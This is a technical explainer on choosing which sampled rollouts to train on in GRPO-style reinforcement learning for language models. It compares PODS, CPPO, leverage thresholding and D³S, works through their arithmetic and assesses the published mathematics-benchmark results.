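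The proof turns this into an exchange argument. Suppose a subset with mean $\mu$ has the greatest variance but does not consist of the two ends of the ranking. Then it has a gap somewhere. Either it contains a reward $r_i \le \mu$ but not the next lower one, $r_{i-1}$, or it contains a reward at or above $\mu$ but not the next higher one. In the first case, swap $r_i$ for $r_{i-1}$ and call the new mean $\mu'$. The variance changes by

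$$\frac{1}{m}\,(r_{i-1}-r_i)\,\big[(r_{i-1}-\mu') + (r_i-\mu)\big].$$

The first factor is zero or negative because the rewards are sorted. Both terms in the square brackets are also zero or negative. We assumed that $r_i\le\mu$, and $r_{i-1}\le\mu'$ follows because the swap lowers the mean by only $1/m$ of the amount by which it lowers the reward. So the product is never negative, and the swap cannot reduce the variance. The other case follows by symmetry. Repeating such swaps eventually gives a subset taken from the two ends of the sorted list.

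The algorithm sorts the rewards, which takes $O(n\log n)$ time, and computes running totals (prefix sums) of the rewards and of their squares. For each $k$, it adds and subtracts a few of these totals to get the sum of the kept rewards and the sum of their squares, then applies the variance formula. Each candidate takes constant time, so sorting accounts for most of the running time. The whole computation takes negligible time compared with generating the text.

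For example, take six rollouts with rewards 0, 2, 2, 3, 3 and 3, and an update with room for three.

| $k$ | Rewards kept | Mean | Mean of squares | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 2, 2 | 1.33 | 2.67 | 0.89 |
| 1 | 0, 2, 3 | 1.67 | 4.33 | 1.56 |
| 2 | 0, 3, 3 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| 3 | 3, 3, 3 | 3 | 9 | 0 |

The running totals are 0, 2, 4, 7, 10, 13 for the rewards and 0, 4, 8, 17, 26, 35 for their squares. For $k=2$, the lowest reward contributes 0 to both sums, and the two highest contribute $13-7=6$ and $35-17=18$. The variance is $18/3-(6/3)^2=2$, the greatest of the four, so the rule keeps {0, 3, 3}.

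An uneven split between high and low rewards can give the greatest variance, even when $m$ is even. If the update used four of these six rollouts, {0, 3, 3, 3} would have a variance of 1.69, while the balanced {0, 2, 3, 3} would have a variance of only 1.5.

These rewards could come from Xu and colleagues' three-part scheme for correctness, format and tags. A 3 is then a correct answer in the right format, a 2 would typically be a wrong answer in the right format, and a 0 is a wrong answer with no formatting. Max-variance selection discards both well-formatted wrong answers, although comparing them with the 3s is the cleanest way to teach the model arithmetic. The remaining responses differ as much in formatting as in correctness.

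This problem probably goes away by itself once the model has learned the format, because nearly all rewards are then 2 or 3, depending only on whether the answer is right. But whenever a reward is the sum of several others, their relative weights also determine which rollouts the selection keeps.

### Right and wrong answers

With 0/1 rewards, variance is greatest at an even split, so the rule keeps the numbers of right and wrong rollouts as close to equal as the pool allows. Xu and colleagues prove that in this case, when $m$ is even, taking the $m/2$ highest and $m/2$ lowest rewards is always optimal, so searching over $k$ is unnecessary.

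Suppose 6 of 64 rollouts are correct and $m=16$. The 8 rollouts with the highest rewards are the 6 correct ones and 2 wrong ones, and the 8 with the lowest rewards are all wrong. The update therefore uses all 6 correct rollouts and 10 wrong ones. Reward variance rises from 0.085 in the pool to 0.234 in the subset, close to the maximum of 0.25.

A random choice of 16 would contain 1.5 correct rollouts on average, and about 16% of the time it would contain none. If successes and failures are equally noisy, as Goel and Li assume, the 16 rollouts that PODS keeps have 92% of the total leverage of all 64.

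If 32 of the 64 responses are correct, the rule keeps eight correct and eight incorrect, which is what a random choice would give on average. Selecting by reward then does little beyond making the update smaller. The benefit should therefore come mainly from prompts where one outcome is much rarer than the other, and a good part of it comes from the larger pool, which is less likely to miss the rarer outcome. Selection lets a trainer use the larger pool without making the update larger.

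### Rollouts with equal rewards

In the example with six correct rollouts, the rule does not determine which 10 of the 58 wrong ones to keep. All of the roughly 52 billion possible choices have the same reward variance, because every wrong rollout has a reward of 0, whether it contains a single slip in the last line or is gibberish.

In practice, the choice among rollouts with equal rewards depends on how the sorting routine orders them. This is harmless if that order is unrelated to content, but it might not be if the system lists rollouts in the order they finish. A sort that preserves the order of ties would then put the shortest failures first, and the updates would discourage short wrong answers more than long ones. Shuffling the rollouts before sorting avoids this. Some other selection methods break ties by content.

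A finer-grained score removes most ties. *CoDistill-GRPO* (Kwon, Sun and colleagues, 2026) trains a small model and a large one together, mostly on text that the small one generates. It adds to each rollout's ordinary reward a term that increases with how much more probable the text is under the large model than under the small one. It samples 14 rollouts and keeps the four with the highest combined scores and the four with the lowest. Two wrong answers then rarely tie, and the one that is less probable under the large model is usually more likely to be in the bottom four.

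Kwon and colleagues credit PODS for the idea but fix the split at four and four. An evenly split subset does not always have the greatest variance when scores can take many values, as the earlier example of choosing four rollouts shows.

It is also hard to tell from their results how much the selection contributes. The small model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, averaged between 48.8% and 49.9% on four mathematics benchmarks, depending on the settings, against 47.1% with GRPO. But the GRPO runs sampled only eight rollouts per prompt and did not use the large model. A third method, which used the same selection of 8 rollouts from 14 but learned from a large model that stayed fixed, reached 48.3%.

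### Comparison with other selection rules

Xu and colleagues compared four rules for selecting rollouts by training Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on GSM8K with a single L40S GPU. They used LoRA, which saves memory by training a small set of added weights and leaving the original weights unchanged. Each rule kept 16 of 64 rollouts, and max-variance selection gave the best test accuracy.

The comparison with random selection is the most informative because random and max-variance selection sample the same number of rollouts and update on the same number. The difference in accuracy therefore has to come from which rollouts they keep. Updating on a random 16 of 64 rollouts is the same in expectation as running GRPO with 16, and Xu and colleagues describe it in their conference slides as GRPO "with a slower inference step".

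Percentile selection, which takes rollouts at even intervals along the reward ranking, is similar to random selection when rewards are 0 or 1. It roughly reproduces the proportions of the pool, so if 6 of 64 rollouts are correct, it keeps one or two of them. It avoids the unlucky draws possible with random selection but doesn't increase the contrast in rewards.

The fourth rule keeps the 16 rollouts with the highest rewards. Xu and colleagues attribute its poor performance to the lack of negative feedback, since the model never learns what to avoid. This is probably part of the reason, but the rule also had a more basic problem.

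PODS computes advantages within the kept subset. Once formatting is no longer an issue, any prompt with at least 16 correct rollouts out of 64 yields a subset with zero variance and contributes nothing. This will happen on most prompts with a success rate well above 25%, and a model that is already decent at grade-school arithmetic succeeds that often on many prompts.

The experiment therefore shows that selecting the highest-reward responses works badly when advantages are computed after selection. It is weak evidence against training on successes in general, because that would need a baseline from outside the kept subset.

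These results come from one small model and one dataset. Still, max-variance selection beat random selection, as expected from the signal-to-noise calculations for rare outcomes, and both methods took the same time per step.

### How many rollouts to sample and how many to keep

Xu and colleagues varied the pool size and the update size separately on the same model, dataset and GPU. They first held the update size $m$ at 16 and tried pools of 16, 32, 64, 128 and 256. Accuracy after a given training time was best with a pool of about 64 and declined beyond 128. The worst pool sizes were 16, which is ordinary GRPO with no selection, and 256.

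With a pool of 256, sampling took so long that the model completed far fewer updates in the same time, so the decline does not mean that a larger pool made each update worse. A larger pool lengthens every step, and the time per step rose more steeply once the pool filled the GPU's memory.

Each additional rollout helps less as the pool grows. With 0/1 rewards and $m=16$, the subset's reward variance is greatest when it has eight rollouts of each outcome, so once the pool contains eight of each, enlarging it adds no variance. The table gives the success rates at which a pool contains, on average, at least eight rollouts of each outcome.

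| Pool size | Success rates with eight or more of each outcome on average |
|---|---|
| 16 | 50% only |
| 32 | 25% to 75% |
| 64 | 12.5% to 87.5% |
| 128 | 6% to 94% |
| 256 | 3% to 97% |

Increasing the pool from 16 to 64 responses covers most of the range. A further increase to 256 quadruples the sampling to balance prompts that the model almost always solves or almost always fails. The experiment did not test whether the best pool size depends on the training set, but by this reasoning it should, and a set with many very hard problems could justify a larger pool.

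Xu and colleagues then held the pool at 64 and reduced the update size $m$ from 16 to 8, 4 and 2. Accuracy changed little until $m$ was 4 or less, although it varied more as $m$ fell. When $m$ is 2, the model learns from one of its best attempts and one of its worst, and the update depends heavily on which two are chosen.

Xu and colleagues advise a ratio $n/m$ of 2 to 4, and used 4 throughout their main experiments. That range seems a sensible starting point, but it comes from experiments with short solutions on one GPU, and the best ratio depends on how much compute sampling and updating take.

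In some tasks, selection can save a larger share of the computation than in mathematics. Liu, Qian and colleagues (2026) trained models to call external software functions in *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training*, and found that updates took three to five times as much computation as sampling. In multi-turn tasks, updates took most of the time even with four rollouts per prompt. They attribute this to the short outputs and to their program splitting each multi-step interaction into several training samples.

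Liu and colleagues therefore adopted max-variance selection and a filter that temporarily skips prompts the model has recently solved on every attempt. Training reached comparable accuracy 1.7 times as fast on single-turn tasks with Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and 2.6 times as fast on multi-turn tasks with Qwen3-4B.

These figures are for the two techniques combined, so we can't tell from them how much max-variance selection contributed. The filter could account for much of the effect, because in both settings only about 20% of prompts produced rollouts with differing rewards. Selecting among rollouts can't help with the other 80%, since every subset of a zero-variance group also has zero variance.

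Xu and colleagues raise another objection to their own method. With a budget of 64 rollouts, a trainer could generate 16 for each of four prompts, update on all 64 and accumulate the gradients. The update would take longer than with 16 rollouts selected from a single prompt, but the model would learn from four problems instead of one. They suggest this might bring similar gains where training needs a wide variety of prompts, and leave the right balance as an open question. The two sweeps varied only $n$ and $m$, so they can't be used to settle it.

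### Selecting across several prompts

A training batch usually contains many prompts, and PODS uses $m$ rollouts from each in the update, even when all of a prompt's rollouts have the same reward. Pooling the batch's rollouts and choosing the subset with the greatest overall variance, in order to favor prompts whose rollouts differ in reward, can fail badly with raw rewards.

Suppose the model attempts three prompts eight times each, solving the easy one every time, the medium one four times, and the hard one never, and that the update has room for eight rollouts. Any four correct and four wrong rollouts give the greatest reward variance, including four successes on the easy prompt and four failures on the hard one. In that selection, all the rollouts for a given prompt have the same reward, so the differences in reward reflect only the difficulty of the prompts and don't help distinguish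 good answers from bad ones.

With partial credit, a few prompts can fill most of the subset. Suppose the model still gets the format wrong on one prompt, so its failures there earn 0, while failures on all the other prompts earn 2. The lowest rewards in the batch then all come from that one prompt. Until its failures run out, the other prompts can contribute only successes, with no failures from the same prompt to compare them to.

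Xu and colleagues avoid this by applying the rule to each prompt separately, then combining the selected rollouts into one batch. Every prompt contributes $m$ rollouts, and the contrast is always between answers to the same prompt. The drawback is that zero-variance groups also contribute $m$ rollouts, unless a separate filter removes them.

In *Learning More with Less*, Wang, Yang and colleagues select rollouts across the whole batch but maximize the variance of the advantages instead of the rewards. A success on a prompt that the model always solves has an advantage of zero, so it no longer counts as a high score. In the example with three prompts, the update would use only the medium prompt's eight rollouts.

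But this does not guarantee an even spread over prompts. A lone success among eight rollouts has an advantage of about 2.6, while a success in an evenly split group has an advantage of 1. Rollouts from prompts with a single success or a single failure are therefore chosen first, and a batch may contain only a few such prompts. To address the risk of overfitting to high-signal rollouts, *Learning More with Less* also uses a schedule that discards many rollouts early in training and gradually fewer later.

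## Keeping the rollouts with the largest advantages

Max-variance selection evaluates a subset as a whole. A simpler approach is to evaluate each rollout separately and keep those whose advantages have the largest absolute values. Lin, Lin and colleagues proposed this rule in *CPPO* (2025), a month before PODS appeared. The name stands for Completion Pruning Policy Optimization, where a "completion" is a rollout.

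### Discarding rollouts before the forward pass

GRPO with a drift penalty needs the probability of every token in an update under three models: the current model, the frozen copy that generated the text, and the reference model. Lin and colleagues therefore count 192 forward passes for the 64 rollouts per question in *DeepSeekMath*.

If we ignore the drift penalty, a token's gradient is the product of its probability ratio, its advantage and the gradient of its log probability. The training program has to run the rollout through the network to get the ratio and the log-probability gradient, but it can compute the advantage from the rewards alone. If the advantage is close to zero, the product is too, so the program can skip the rollout without running a forward pass.

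A CPPO step works as follows:

1. The model samples $n$ rollouts for each prompt, and the reward function scores them.
2. The program computes advantages from the rewards of all $n$.
3. It keeps the $m$ rollouts with the largest absolute advantages.
4. It runs only those $m$ through the three models and updates on them.

Unlike PODS, CPPO does not recompute the advantages after selection, so it can update on a single rollout per prompt. Recomputing would compare that rollout only with itself and give it an advantage of zero.

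Lin and colleagues first describe a version of the rule that keeps every rollout whose absolute advantage exceeds a threshold. With several GPUs, one may end up with more rollouts than the others, which then have to wait for it. Fixing $m$ gives every GPU the same load. In *Learn from the Gap*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) object that such a uniform rule discards too many rollouts on some questions and too few on others, and that it does not shorten sampling.

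### Filling the freed memory with other prompts

If a GPU has room for 16 rollouts per prompt and only four are kept, three quarters of that room is unused. CPPO fills it with selected rollouts from additional prompts. Each step then covers four times as many prompts, so a pass through the training set takes a quarter as many steps. The total amount of sampling stays the same because the model still generates 16 rollouts for every prompt.

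This refilling accounts for much of the speed-up. When Lin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on MATH, a set of competition problems, and discarded half the rollouts, selection alone made training 1.23 times as fast, while selection and refilling together made it 1.65 times as fast.

Refilling also means that the model makes fewer updates, each averaged over more prompts. To test whether this explained CPPO's accuracy, Lin and colleagues ran GRPO with the same number of prompts per step and only $m$ rollouts sampled for each. CPPO was consistently more accurate. But CPPO chose its $m$ rollouts from 16 and computed their advantages from all 16, whereas GRPO computed its advantages from only $m$ rewards. With $m=2$, both advantages in a GRPO group are zero whenever the two rewards are equal, so the group provides no learning signal. The comparison therefore shows that selecting from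 a large pool worked better than using a small pool without selection, but not how much of the gain came from the selection rule.

### How much faster, and where the time went

The main experiments used groups of 16 rollouts, each at most 1,024 tokens long. Lin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on GSM8K with two GPUs and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on MATH with four. They discarded 50%, 75%, 87.5% or 93.75% of the rollouts.

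| Rollouts kept of 16 | GSM8K accuracy | GSM8K speed-up | MATH accuracy | MATH speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 (GRPO) | 77.05% | 1 | 75.2% | 1 |
| 8 | 77.67% | 1.81 | 75.2% | 1.65 |
| 4 | 78.81% | 3.27 | 77.2% | 2.62 |
| 2 | 80.41% | 4.89 | 75.2% | 3.51 |
| 1 | 78.20% | 8.32 | 72.8% | 4.05 |

The largest reported speedups without a loss of accuracy were 8.32 times on GSM8K and 3.51 times on MATH. Lin and colleagues revised these to 7.98 and 3.48 in the version published at NeurIPS 2025.

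These speed-ups are only possible if sampling takes a small share of the training time. The training times lie close to a straight line in the number of rollouts kept. Extending that line to zero rollouts leaves about 1,800 seconds on GSM8K, or 8% of GRPO's time, and about 6,400 seconds on MATH, or 19%, which includes all of the sampling. In a system where sampling takes 70% of a step, removing the update would make training only 1.43 times as fast. Sampling's share was small in these experiments partly because the responses were short and because the drift penalty increased the time the update spent on each rollout.

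The accuracy figures are less clear. GSM8K has 1,319 test problems, so the choice of problems alone gives each score a standard error of about 1.1 percentage points. Lin and colleagues report one score per setting. The 7B model's scores on two harder competition sets show no trend either. On AIME 2024 they range from 5.83% to 10%, a difference of five correct attempts out of 120.

Lin and colleagues compared selection rules on GSM8K, keeping 8 of 16 rollouts each time. Accuracy was 77.67% when they kept the rollouts with the largest absolute advantages, as CPPO does, 76.98% when they chose at random, and 74.23% when they kept those with the smallest absolute advantages. Discarding the rollouts with large advantages evidently does harm. But the gap between CPPO and random selection is about nine test problems, which is weak evidence that CPPO's rule is better. The rule might do better at higher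 discard rates, where the choice matters more, but Lin and colleagues did not compare the rules at those rates.

### Partial credit

Lin and colleagues explain CPPO's higher accuracy by the quality of the rollouts it keeps, and the explanation depends on partial credit. On GSM8K they gave 1 point for the right format and 2 for the right answer, or 1.5 if the answer matched only after some parsing. A response can therefore be right in both respects, wrong in both, or right in only one. For one question they show a response of each kind:

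| Format | Answer | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 2.01 |
| Wrong | Wrong | −1.26 |
| Right | Wrong | 0.04 |
| Wrong | Right | 0.69 |

They consider the two mixed responses misleading, because a positive advantage makes the model more likely to repeat something partly wrong. Mixed responses tend to fall in the middle of the reward range, so selecting by absolute advantage removes them.

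This can't explain much, because GRPO already weights rollouts by their advantages. The wrong answer with an advantage of 0.04 has only 2% of the influence of the fully correct response. The explanation also stops applying once the model has learned the format, because there are then effectively only two reward levels. The rollouts with small advantages are then those with the more common outcome, and CPPO discards sound examples of that outcome.

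### Two failures, or one of each?

When there are only two possible rewards, CPPO selects rollouts with the rarer outcome first and adds those with the more common outcome only if there is room left in the update. Max-variance selection also favors the rarer outcome, but limits it to half the update.

Suppose 14 of 16 rollouts are correct and the update uses only two. The mean reward is 0.875 and the standard deviation is 0.331, so each success has an advantage of +0.38 and each failure has an advantage of −2.65. CPPO keeps the two failures. Max-variance selection keeps one success and one failure, since two equal rewards have no variance. If the update used eight rollouts, both rules would keep the two failures and six successes.

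If successes and failures are equally noisy, as Goel and Li assume, CPPO's choice is better here. A failure has a leverage of 7 and a success has a leverage of 1/7, so the two failures are worth 14 effective samples out of the group's 16, and the mixed pair is worth 7.1. PODS reduces the mixed pair's worth to 4.6 because it recomputes the advantages as +1 and −1, so the common success has as much weight as the rare failure and adds as much noise.

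The calculation covers a single small update and assumes a reliable grader. If the grader has wrongly rejected those two answers, CPPO's whole update for the prompt is mistaken, while the mixed pair still contains one correctly labeled response. The calculation also doesn't show how a model changes over many updates if it learns only what to avoid from its easy prompts.

When the outcomes are evenly split, all absolute advantages equal 1, so CPPO can't rank the rollouts. The two it keeps could be two successes, two failures or one of each, depending on how the program breaks ties. Max-variance selection always keeps one of each.

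### Leverage thresholding

Leverage is the square of the advantage when rewards are 0 or 1, so ranking rollouts by leverage gives the same order as CPPO. The leverage-based method that Goel and Li introduced in March 2026 differs from CPPO by keeping the smallest set of rollouts whose leverage adds up to a share $\ell$ of the group's total. Like CPPO, it computes the success rate and the advantages before discarding any rollouts.

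The number of rollouts kept therefore depends on how lopsided the group is. For a group of 32, the size used in the experiments, the rule gives the following numbers.

| Correct rollouts of 32 | Leverage of a success | Leverage of a failure | Kept at $\ell=0.6$ | Kept at $\ell=0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15 | 0.07 | 2 correct | 2 correct |
| 8 | 3 | 0.33 | 7 correct | 8 correct, 15 wrong |
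| 16 | 1 | 1 | any 20 | any 29 |
| 28 | 0.14 | 7 | 3 wrong | 4 wrong, 6 correct |

A fixed $m$ would keep as many rollouts from the evenly split group as from the one with two successes. Here, the first group loses few rollouts, because they are all equally useful, and the second loses 30 that are almost useless. Zero-variance groups have no leverage, so a program has to handle them separately.

Goel and Li apply the threshold separately to each prompt's rollouts so that every prompt stays in the batch. Selecting the highest-leverage rollouts from the whole batch would leave some prompts with few or none, which would shrink the effective training set.

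The possible gain depends on the mix of success rates. In a simulation with success rates spread evenly between 0 and 1, the 20% of rollouts with the highest leverage held 60% of the total leverage. Integration gives a similar figure, 61%, if the program takes the top fifth of rollouts for each prompt. The top half holds 81%, and each remaining rollout adds only about 0.4 effective samples.

Real training sets are often less favorable. Goel and Li removed problems that the starting model solved in none or all of four attempts, mostly those with lopsided groups. If success rates had been evenly spread before that filter, the top fifth would hold about 50% of the leverage afterward.

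#### Moving GPUs from training to sampling

Goel and Li used an asynchronous system with separate GPUs for sampling and for updates. The update needs fewer GPUs when it processes fewer rollouts, so the other GPUs can generate more text.

They trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems with a single machine of eight B200 GPUs, using 24 prompts per step.

| Run | GPUs for updates | GPUs for sampling | Threshold $\ell$ |
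|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 3 | 5 | none |
| Baseline | 2 | 6 | none |
| Thresholding | 2 | 6 | 0.88 and 0.9 |
| Thresholding | 1 | 7 | 0.5 and 0.6 |

With three GPUs for updates, the baseline spent part of its time waiting for rollouts, and with two, the updates could not keep up. Goel and Li chose the thresholds so that rollout generation and updates ran at about the same speed.

Goel and Li report that thresholding completed steps faster, processed more leverage per unit of time, and reached the same or better scores than the baselines in every run. Because responses shortened by different amounts across runs, they also compared steps with equal average response length, and most thresholding runs were still faster. They plot these results but do not state the size of the speed-up. Each baseline split has one run, and each thresholding split has two, at different thresholds. Goel and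 Li attribute the differences between the two thresholding runs on each split mostly to random variation, so it is hard to know how much of the gap to the baseline is also random.

The reported gain is also larger than expected from the extra sampling capacity. In the better baseline, training had to wait for rollouts from the five sampling GPUs. Six GPUs should produce 1.2 times as many rollouts, so keeping 90% of the leverage should give about 8% more leverage per hour. Seven should produce 1.4 times as many, but with thresholds of 0.5 and 0.6, leverage per hour would probably be slightly below the baseline's, even allowing for sets that overshoot the threshold. Unless sampling speed increases by a larger factor than the number of GPUs, something else must have contributed to the gain.

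Part of the benefit may come from better balance between updates and sampling. Eight GPUs can't be divided into 2.5 and 5.5, and the threshold makes up for that. On a larger cluster, a trainer could get closer to the right division without discarding rollouts. Goel and Li tried five machines, one for updates and four for sampling, with $\ell=0.9$. Thresholding again did better, but they acknowledge that more GPUs for updates would have improved the baseline, since updates were much slower than sampling.

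Leverage thresholding works only with 0/1 rewards. With finer-grained scores, the average gradient of the responses that share a score does not necessarily point towards higher expected reward, so discarding responses by score can change the direction of the update. Goel and Li suggest that the idea might extend to rewards that add up several independent yes/no criteria.

### Advantage variance across the batch

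D³S, short for Dynamic Dual-Level Down-Sampling, is the method in *Learning More with Less*, published at ICLR 2026. It combines elements of PODS and CPPO. Like CPPO, it computes advantages from the full group and leaves them unchanged. It then keeps the max-variance subset of the whole batch's advantages:

$$S^* = \arg\max_{|S|=N} \mathrm{Var}(\{A_i : i \in S\}),$$

where $N$ is the number of prompts times the average number of rollouts to keep for each.

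Within a single group, this picks the same rollouts as PODS but weights them differently, because advantages are rewards shifted and rescaled. If 14 of 16 rollouts are correct and two can be kept, both methods keep one correct and one incorrect rollout. Unlike PODS, D³S uses their original advantages of +0.38 and −2.65, so it gets the full 7.1 effective samples from the pair.

The theoretical case for the rule starts from the fact that PODS rescales its kept rewards to a variance of 1 no matter how much they differ. *Learning More with Less* then derives an upper bound on the gradient that grows with the cube root of the kept advantages' variance. The proof has a gap because it uses an inequality that holds only if the kept advantages average zero. For example, CPPO's two failures have identical advantages, so their variance is zero and the bound would wrongly make their gradient zero. Replacing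 the variance with the mean squared advantage repairs the proof. But the subset with the greatest mean squared advantage is the one with the largest absolute advantages, so the repaired argument supports CPPO's rule instead.

#### Selecting tokens

D³S also chooses among the tokens of the rollouts it keeps. It ranks each token $t$ of rollout $i$ by

$$|A_i| \times H_{i,t}, \qquad H_{i,t} = -\sum_v \pi_\theta(v \mid x, y_{i,<t}) \log \pi_\theta(v \mid x, y_{i,<t}),$$

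and updates only on the highest-ranked few percent. $H$ is the entropy of the model's prediction, a measure of its uncertainty about the next token $v$. It is 0.69 when two tokens are equally likely and 0.06 when one of two has a probability of 99%. The idea is that most tokens in a solution are routine, and that a few uncertain choices decide whether it succeeds.

All tokens in a rollout have the same advantage, so entropy alone determines how they rank within it. Between rollouts, a large advantage can make up for low entropy. In a rare failure with an advantage of −2.65, a fairly predictable token (entropy 0.1) ranks about the same as an even choice between two tokens in a common success with an advantage of +0.38.

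Token selection saves much less computation than dropping whole rollouts, because the program still needs a forward pass to compute the entropy, and the chosen tokens depend on all the text before them. Token selection mainly changes which tokens the model learns from.

The D³S schedule gradually relaxes the selection of both rollouts and tokens. It starts with an average of 8 of the 32 rollouts per prompt and 5% of their tokens, and ends with all 32 rollouts and 20% of their tokens. Versions without the schedule improved faster than GRPO at first but fell behind later in training.

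#### Which parts help?

The experiments used a mixed set of competition mathematics problems and tested the models on seven benchmarks. The table gives the average percentage of problems solved in one attempt. OpenMath2 is a version of Llama 3.1 8B that its developers fine-tuned for mathematics.

| Method | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | OpenMath2 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO on all rollouts | 29.8 | 20.5 | 28.2 |
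| PODS | 34.1 | 20.7 | – |
| Advantage variance within each prompt | 31.3 | 23.5 | 31.0 |
| Advantage variance across the batch | 34.1 | 20.7 | 29.0 |
| Across the batch, with token selection | 31.3 | 20.5 | 28.8 |
| The same with the schedule (full D³S) | 34.3 | 23.8 | 28.7 |
| Full D³S, but within each prompt | – | 24.0 | 30.6 |

On the Qwen model, D³S improved accuracy by 4.5 points over GRPO but only 0.2 over PODS. Its lead over PODS was larger when the model got eight attempts at each problem. The model then solved 56.8% of problems at least once after training with D³S, compared with 54.4% after training with PODS. D³S reached GRPO's accuracy in about half the training time. On the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, D³S was 1.1 points more accurate than GRPO and trained 1.57 times as fast.

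Selecting across the batch helped the Qwen model and hurt both Llama models. *Learning More with Less* attributes this to the uneven quality of Llama's answers. The rule concentrated the update on outliers from a few prompts, and the gradients became large and unstable on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

Adding token selection without the schedule lowered accuracy on all three models. Adding the schedule recovered the lost accuracy on two of them, but the schedule relaxes the selection of both rollouts and tokens. No experiment combined the schedule with rollout selection alone, so there is no evidence here that selecting tokens is useful.

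PODS and the version that works within each prompt should also pick the same rollouts if they keep the same number. They then differ only in whether the program recomputes the advantages after selection. Recomputing them was 2.8 points better on the Qwen model and 2.8 points worse on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Xu and colleagues found recomputing better in their own test, also on a Qwen model. Either the right choice depends on the model, or differences of about three points can arise by chance in experiments like these.

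## Training only on successes or only on failures

CPPO sometimes trains only on failures for one prompt and only on successes for the next, depending on which outcome is rarer. Other methods make the same choice for every prompt. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning trains only on right answers, and negative-only training uses only wrong ones. Both can raise accuracy, although neither method compares right answers with wrong ones.

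One-sided methods give every rollout they keep the same fixed weight, which avoids the zero advantages that hurt highest-reward selection in the PODS comparison.

### Two halves of one objective

Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, give correct responses a reward of +1 and wrong ones −1. The expected reward on a prompt then splits into two parts:

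$$J = \underbrace{\sum_{y\ \text{correct}} \pi_\theta(y \mid x)}_{\text{positive part}} \;-\; \underbrace{\sum_{y\ \text{wrong}} \pi_\theta(y \mid x)}_{\text{negative part}}.$$

Positive-only training raises the total probability of correct responses, which is the success rate $p$, and negative-only training lowers the total probability of wrong ones, which is $1-p$. Raising $p$ is the same as lowering $1-p$, so with exact gradients the two methods would be identical. Any difference between them has to come from estimating the gradient with a handful of samples and applying it, often over several updates that reuse the same samples.

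If successes and failures are equally noisy, as Goel and Li assume, the successes in a group with success rate $p$ account for a fraction $1-p$ of its total leverage, and the failures account for the remaining $p$. Plain REINFORCE, with weights of +1 and −1 and no baseline, uses every rollout but gives common and rare outcomes equal weight. By the same calculation, it uses a fraction $4p(1-p)$ of the available information.

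| Success rate | Successes only | Failures only | Both, weighted +1 and −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 98% | 2% | 8% |
| 10% | 90% | 10% | 36% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| 90% | 10% | 90% | 36% |

Below a success rate of 25%, discarding the failures is better than including them at full weight. Positive-only training still makes updates on prompts that the model always solves, as does negative-only training on prompts that it never solves, and these updates are entirely noise. GRPO makes no updates in either case, because the rewards within each group have zero variance.

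### Training on successes

The term "rejection sampling" comes from computational statistics, where it means drawing from a simple distribution and keeping only the permissible samples (*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). In the version called RAFT (reward-ranked fine-tuning), the current model samples several responses to each prompt, the program keeps the correct ones, and ordinary supervised training makes them more likely. The updated model then generates samples for the next round. With one update per round, the gradient is the REINFORCE gradient with a reward of 1 for correct responses and 0 for incorrect ones.

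In *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025) compared RAFT with several reinforcement-learning methods. They also tested RAFT++, which adds GRPO's probability ratio and clipping. They drew prompts from about 860,000 mathematics problems, sampled four responses to each, and tuned every method separately. The table gives average accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks, with 16 attempts per problem.

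| Method | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama 3.2 3B Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 23.6 | 13.1 |
| RAFT | 52.3 | 25.9 |
| RAFT++ | 56.1 | 27.6 |
| REINFORCE (+1 and −1) | 53.9 | 24.2 |
| PPO | 52.5 | 26.9 |
| GRPO | 56.3 | 28.4 |
| Reinforce-Rej | 56.4 | 28.5 |

RAFT++, which adds the ratio and clipping to RAFT, trained only on successes and came within 0.2 points of GRPO on the Qwen model and 0.8 on the Llama model. On both models, its improvement over RAFT was larger than its gap to GRPO. The improvement depended on clipping, since adding the ratio alone did worse than plain RAFT.

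RAFT++ also learned faster than GRPO for about the first 100 rounds, then slowed down, and GRPO overtook it. The leverage calculation roughly predicts this, because successes hold most of the information early on, when most success rates are low, and their share shrinks as the model improves. Xiong and colleagues instead attribute the slowdown to a rapid fall in the entropy of the model's predictions under RAFT++, which meant the model stopped trying varied approaches. They tested this on the Llama model by raising the upper clipping limit from 1.2 to 1.28, which lets improbable tokens gain more probability in one round. Entropy then fell less, and the model made more progress late in training. This supports their explanation, because the change added no information from failures.

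### Where GRPO's gain comes from

Xiong and colleagues conclude that GRPO's main advantage is that it doesn't train on prompts where every response is wrong. This can explain its lead over plain REINFORCE, the starting point of their ablation, but not its lead over RAFT or RAFT++, which keep only correct responses and so skip those prompts too. The researchers suggest that GRPO's small lead over RAFT++ comes from failures helping to maintain exploration.

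The ablation used only the Llama model and measured reward during training. Removing all-wrong groups from REINFORCE gave the largest improvement, while removing all-correct groups did little. Removing both kinds gave slightly better reward and steadier entropy, and also dividing by the standard deviation added almost nothing. When wrong responses get a reward of −1, training on an all-wrong group lowers the probability of every response in it without indicating what would be better. Such groups are common for a weak model. At a 13% success rate, the Llama model's starting average on the benchmarks, 57% of groups of four contain no correct response.

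The result for another variant doesn't fit this explanation. It subtracted the group's mean reward, which also sets every advantage in an all-wrong group to zero, but this didn't improve reward and moved the model further from its starting point. GRPO makes the same subtraction, so either its division by the standard deviation matters more than the paper suggests, or at least one of these runs was unrepresentative. *NGRPO* (2025) reports that either normalizing the advantages or filtering out the all-wrong groups was enough to bring REINFORCE close to GRPO, and that performance was severely worse without either step.

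Reinforce-Rej removes groups whose rollouts are all correct or all wrong. It keeps every rollout in the remaining groups, weighting correct ones +1 and wrong ones −1, so it selects prompts rather than only successes or only failures. Its accuracy was practically the same as GRPO's, and the trained model drifted less from the starting model.

### Training on failures, and pass@k

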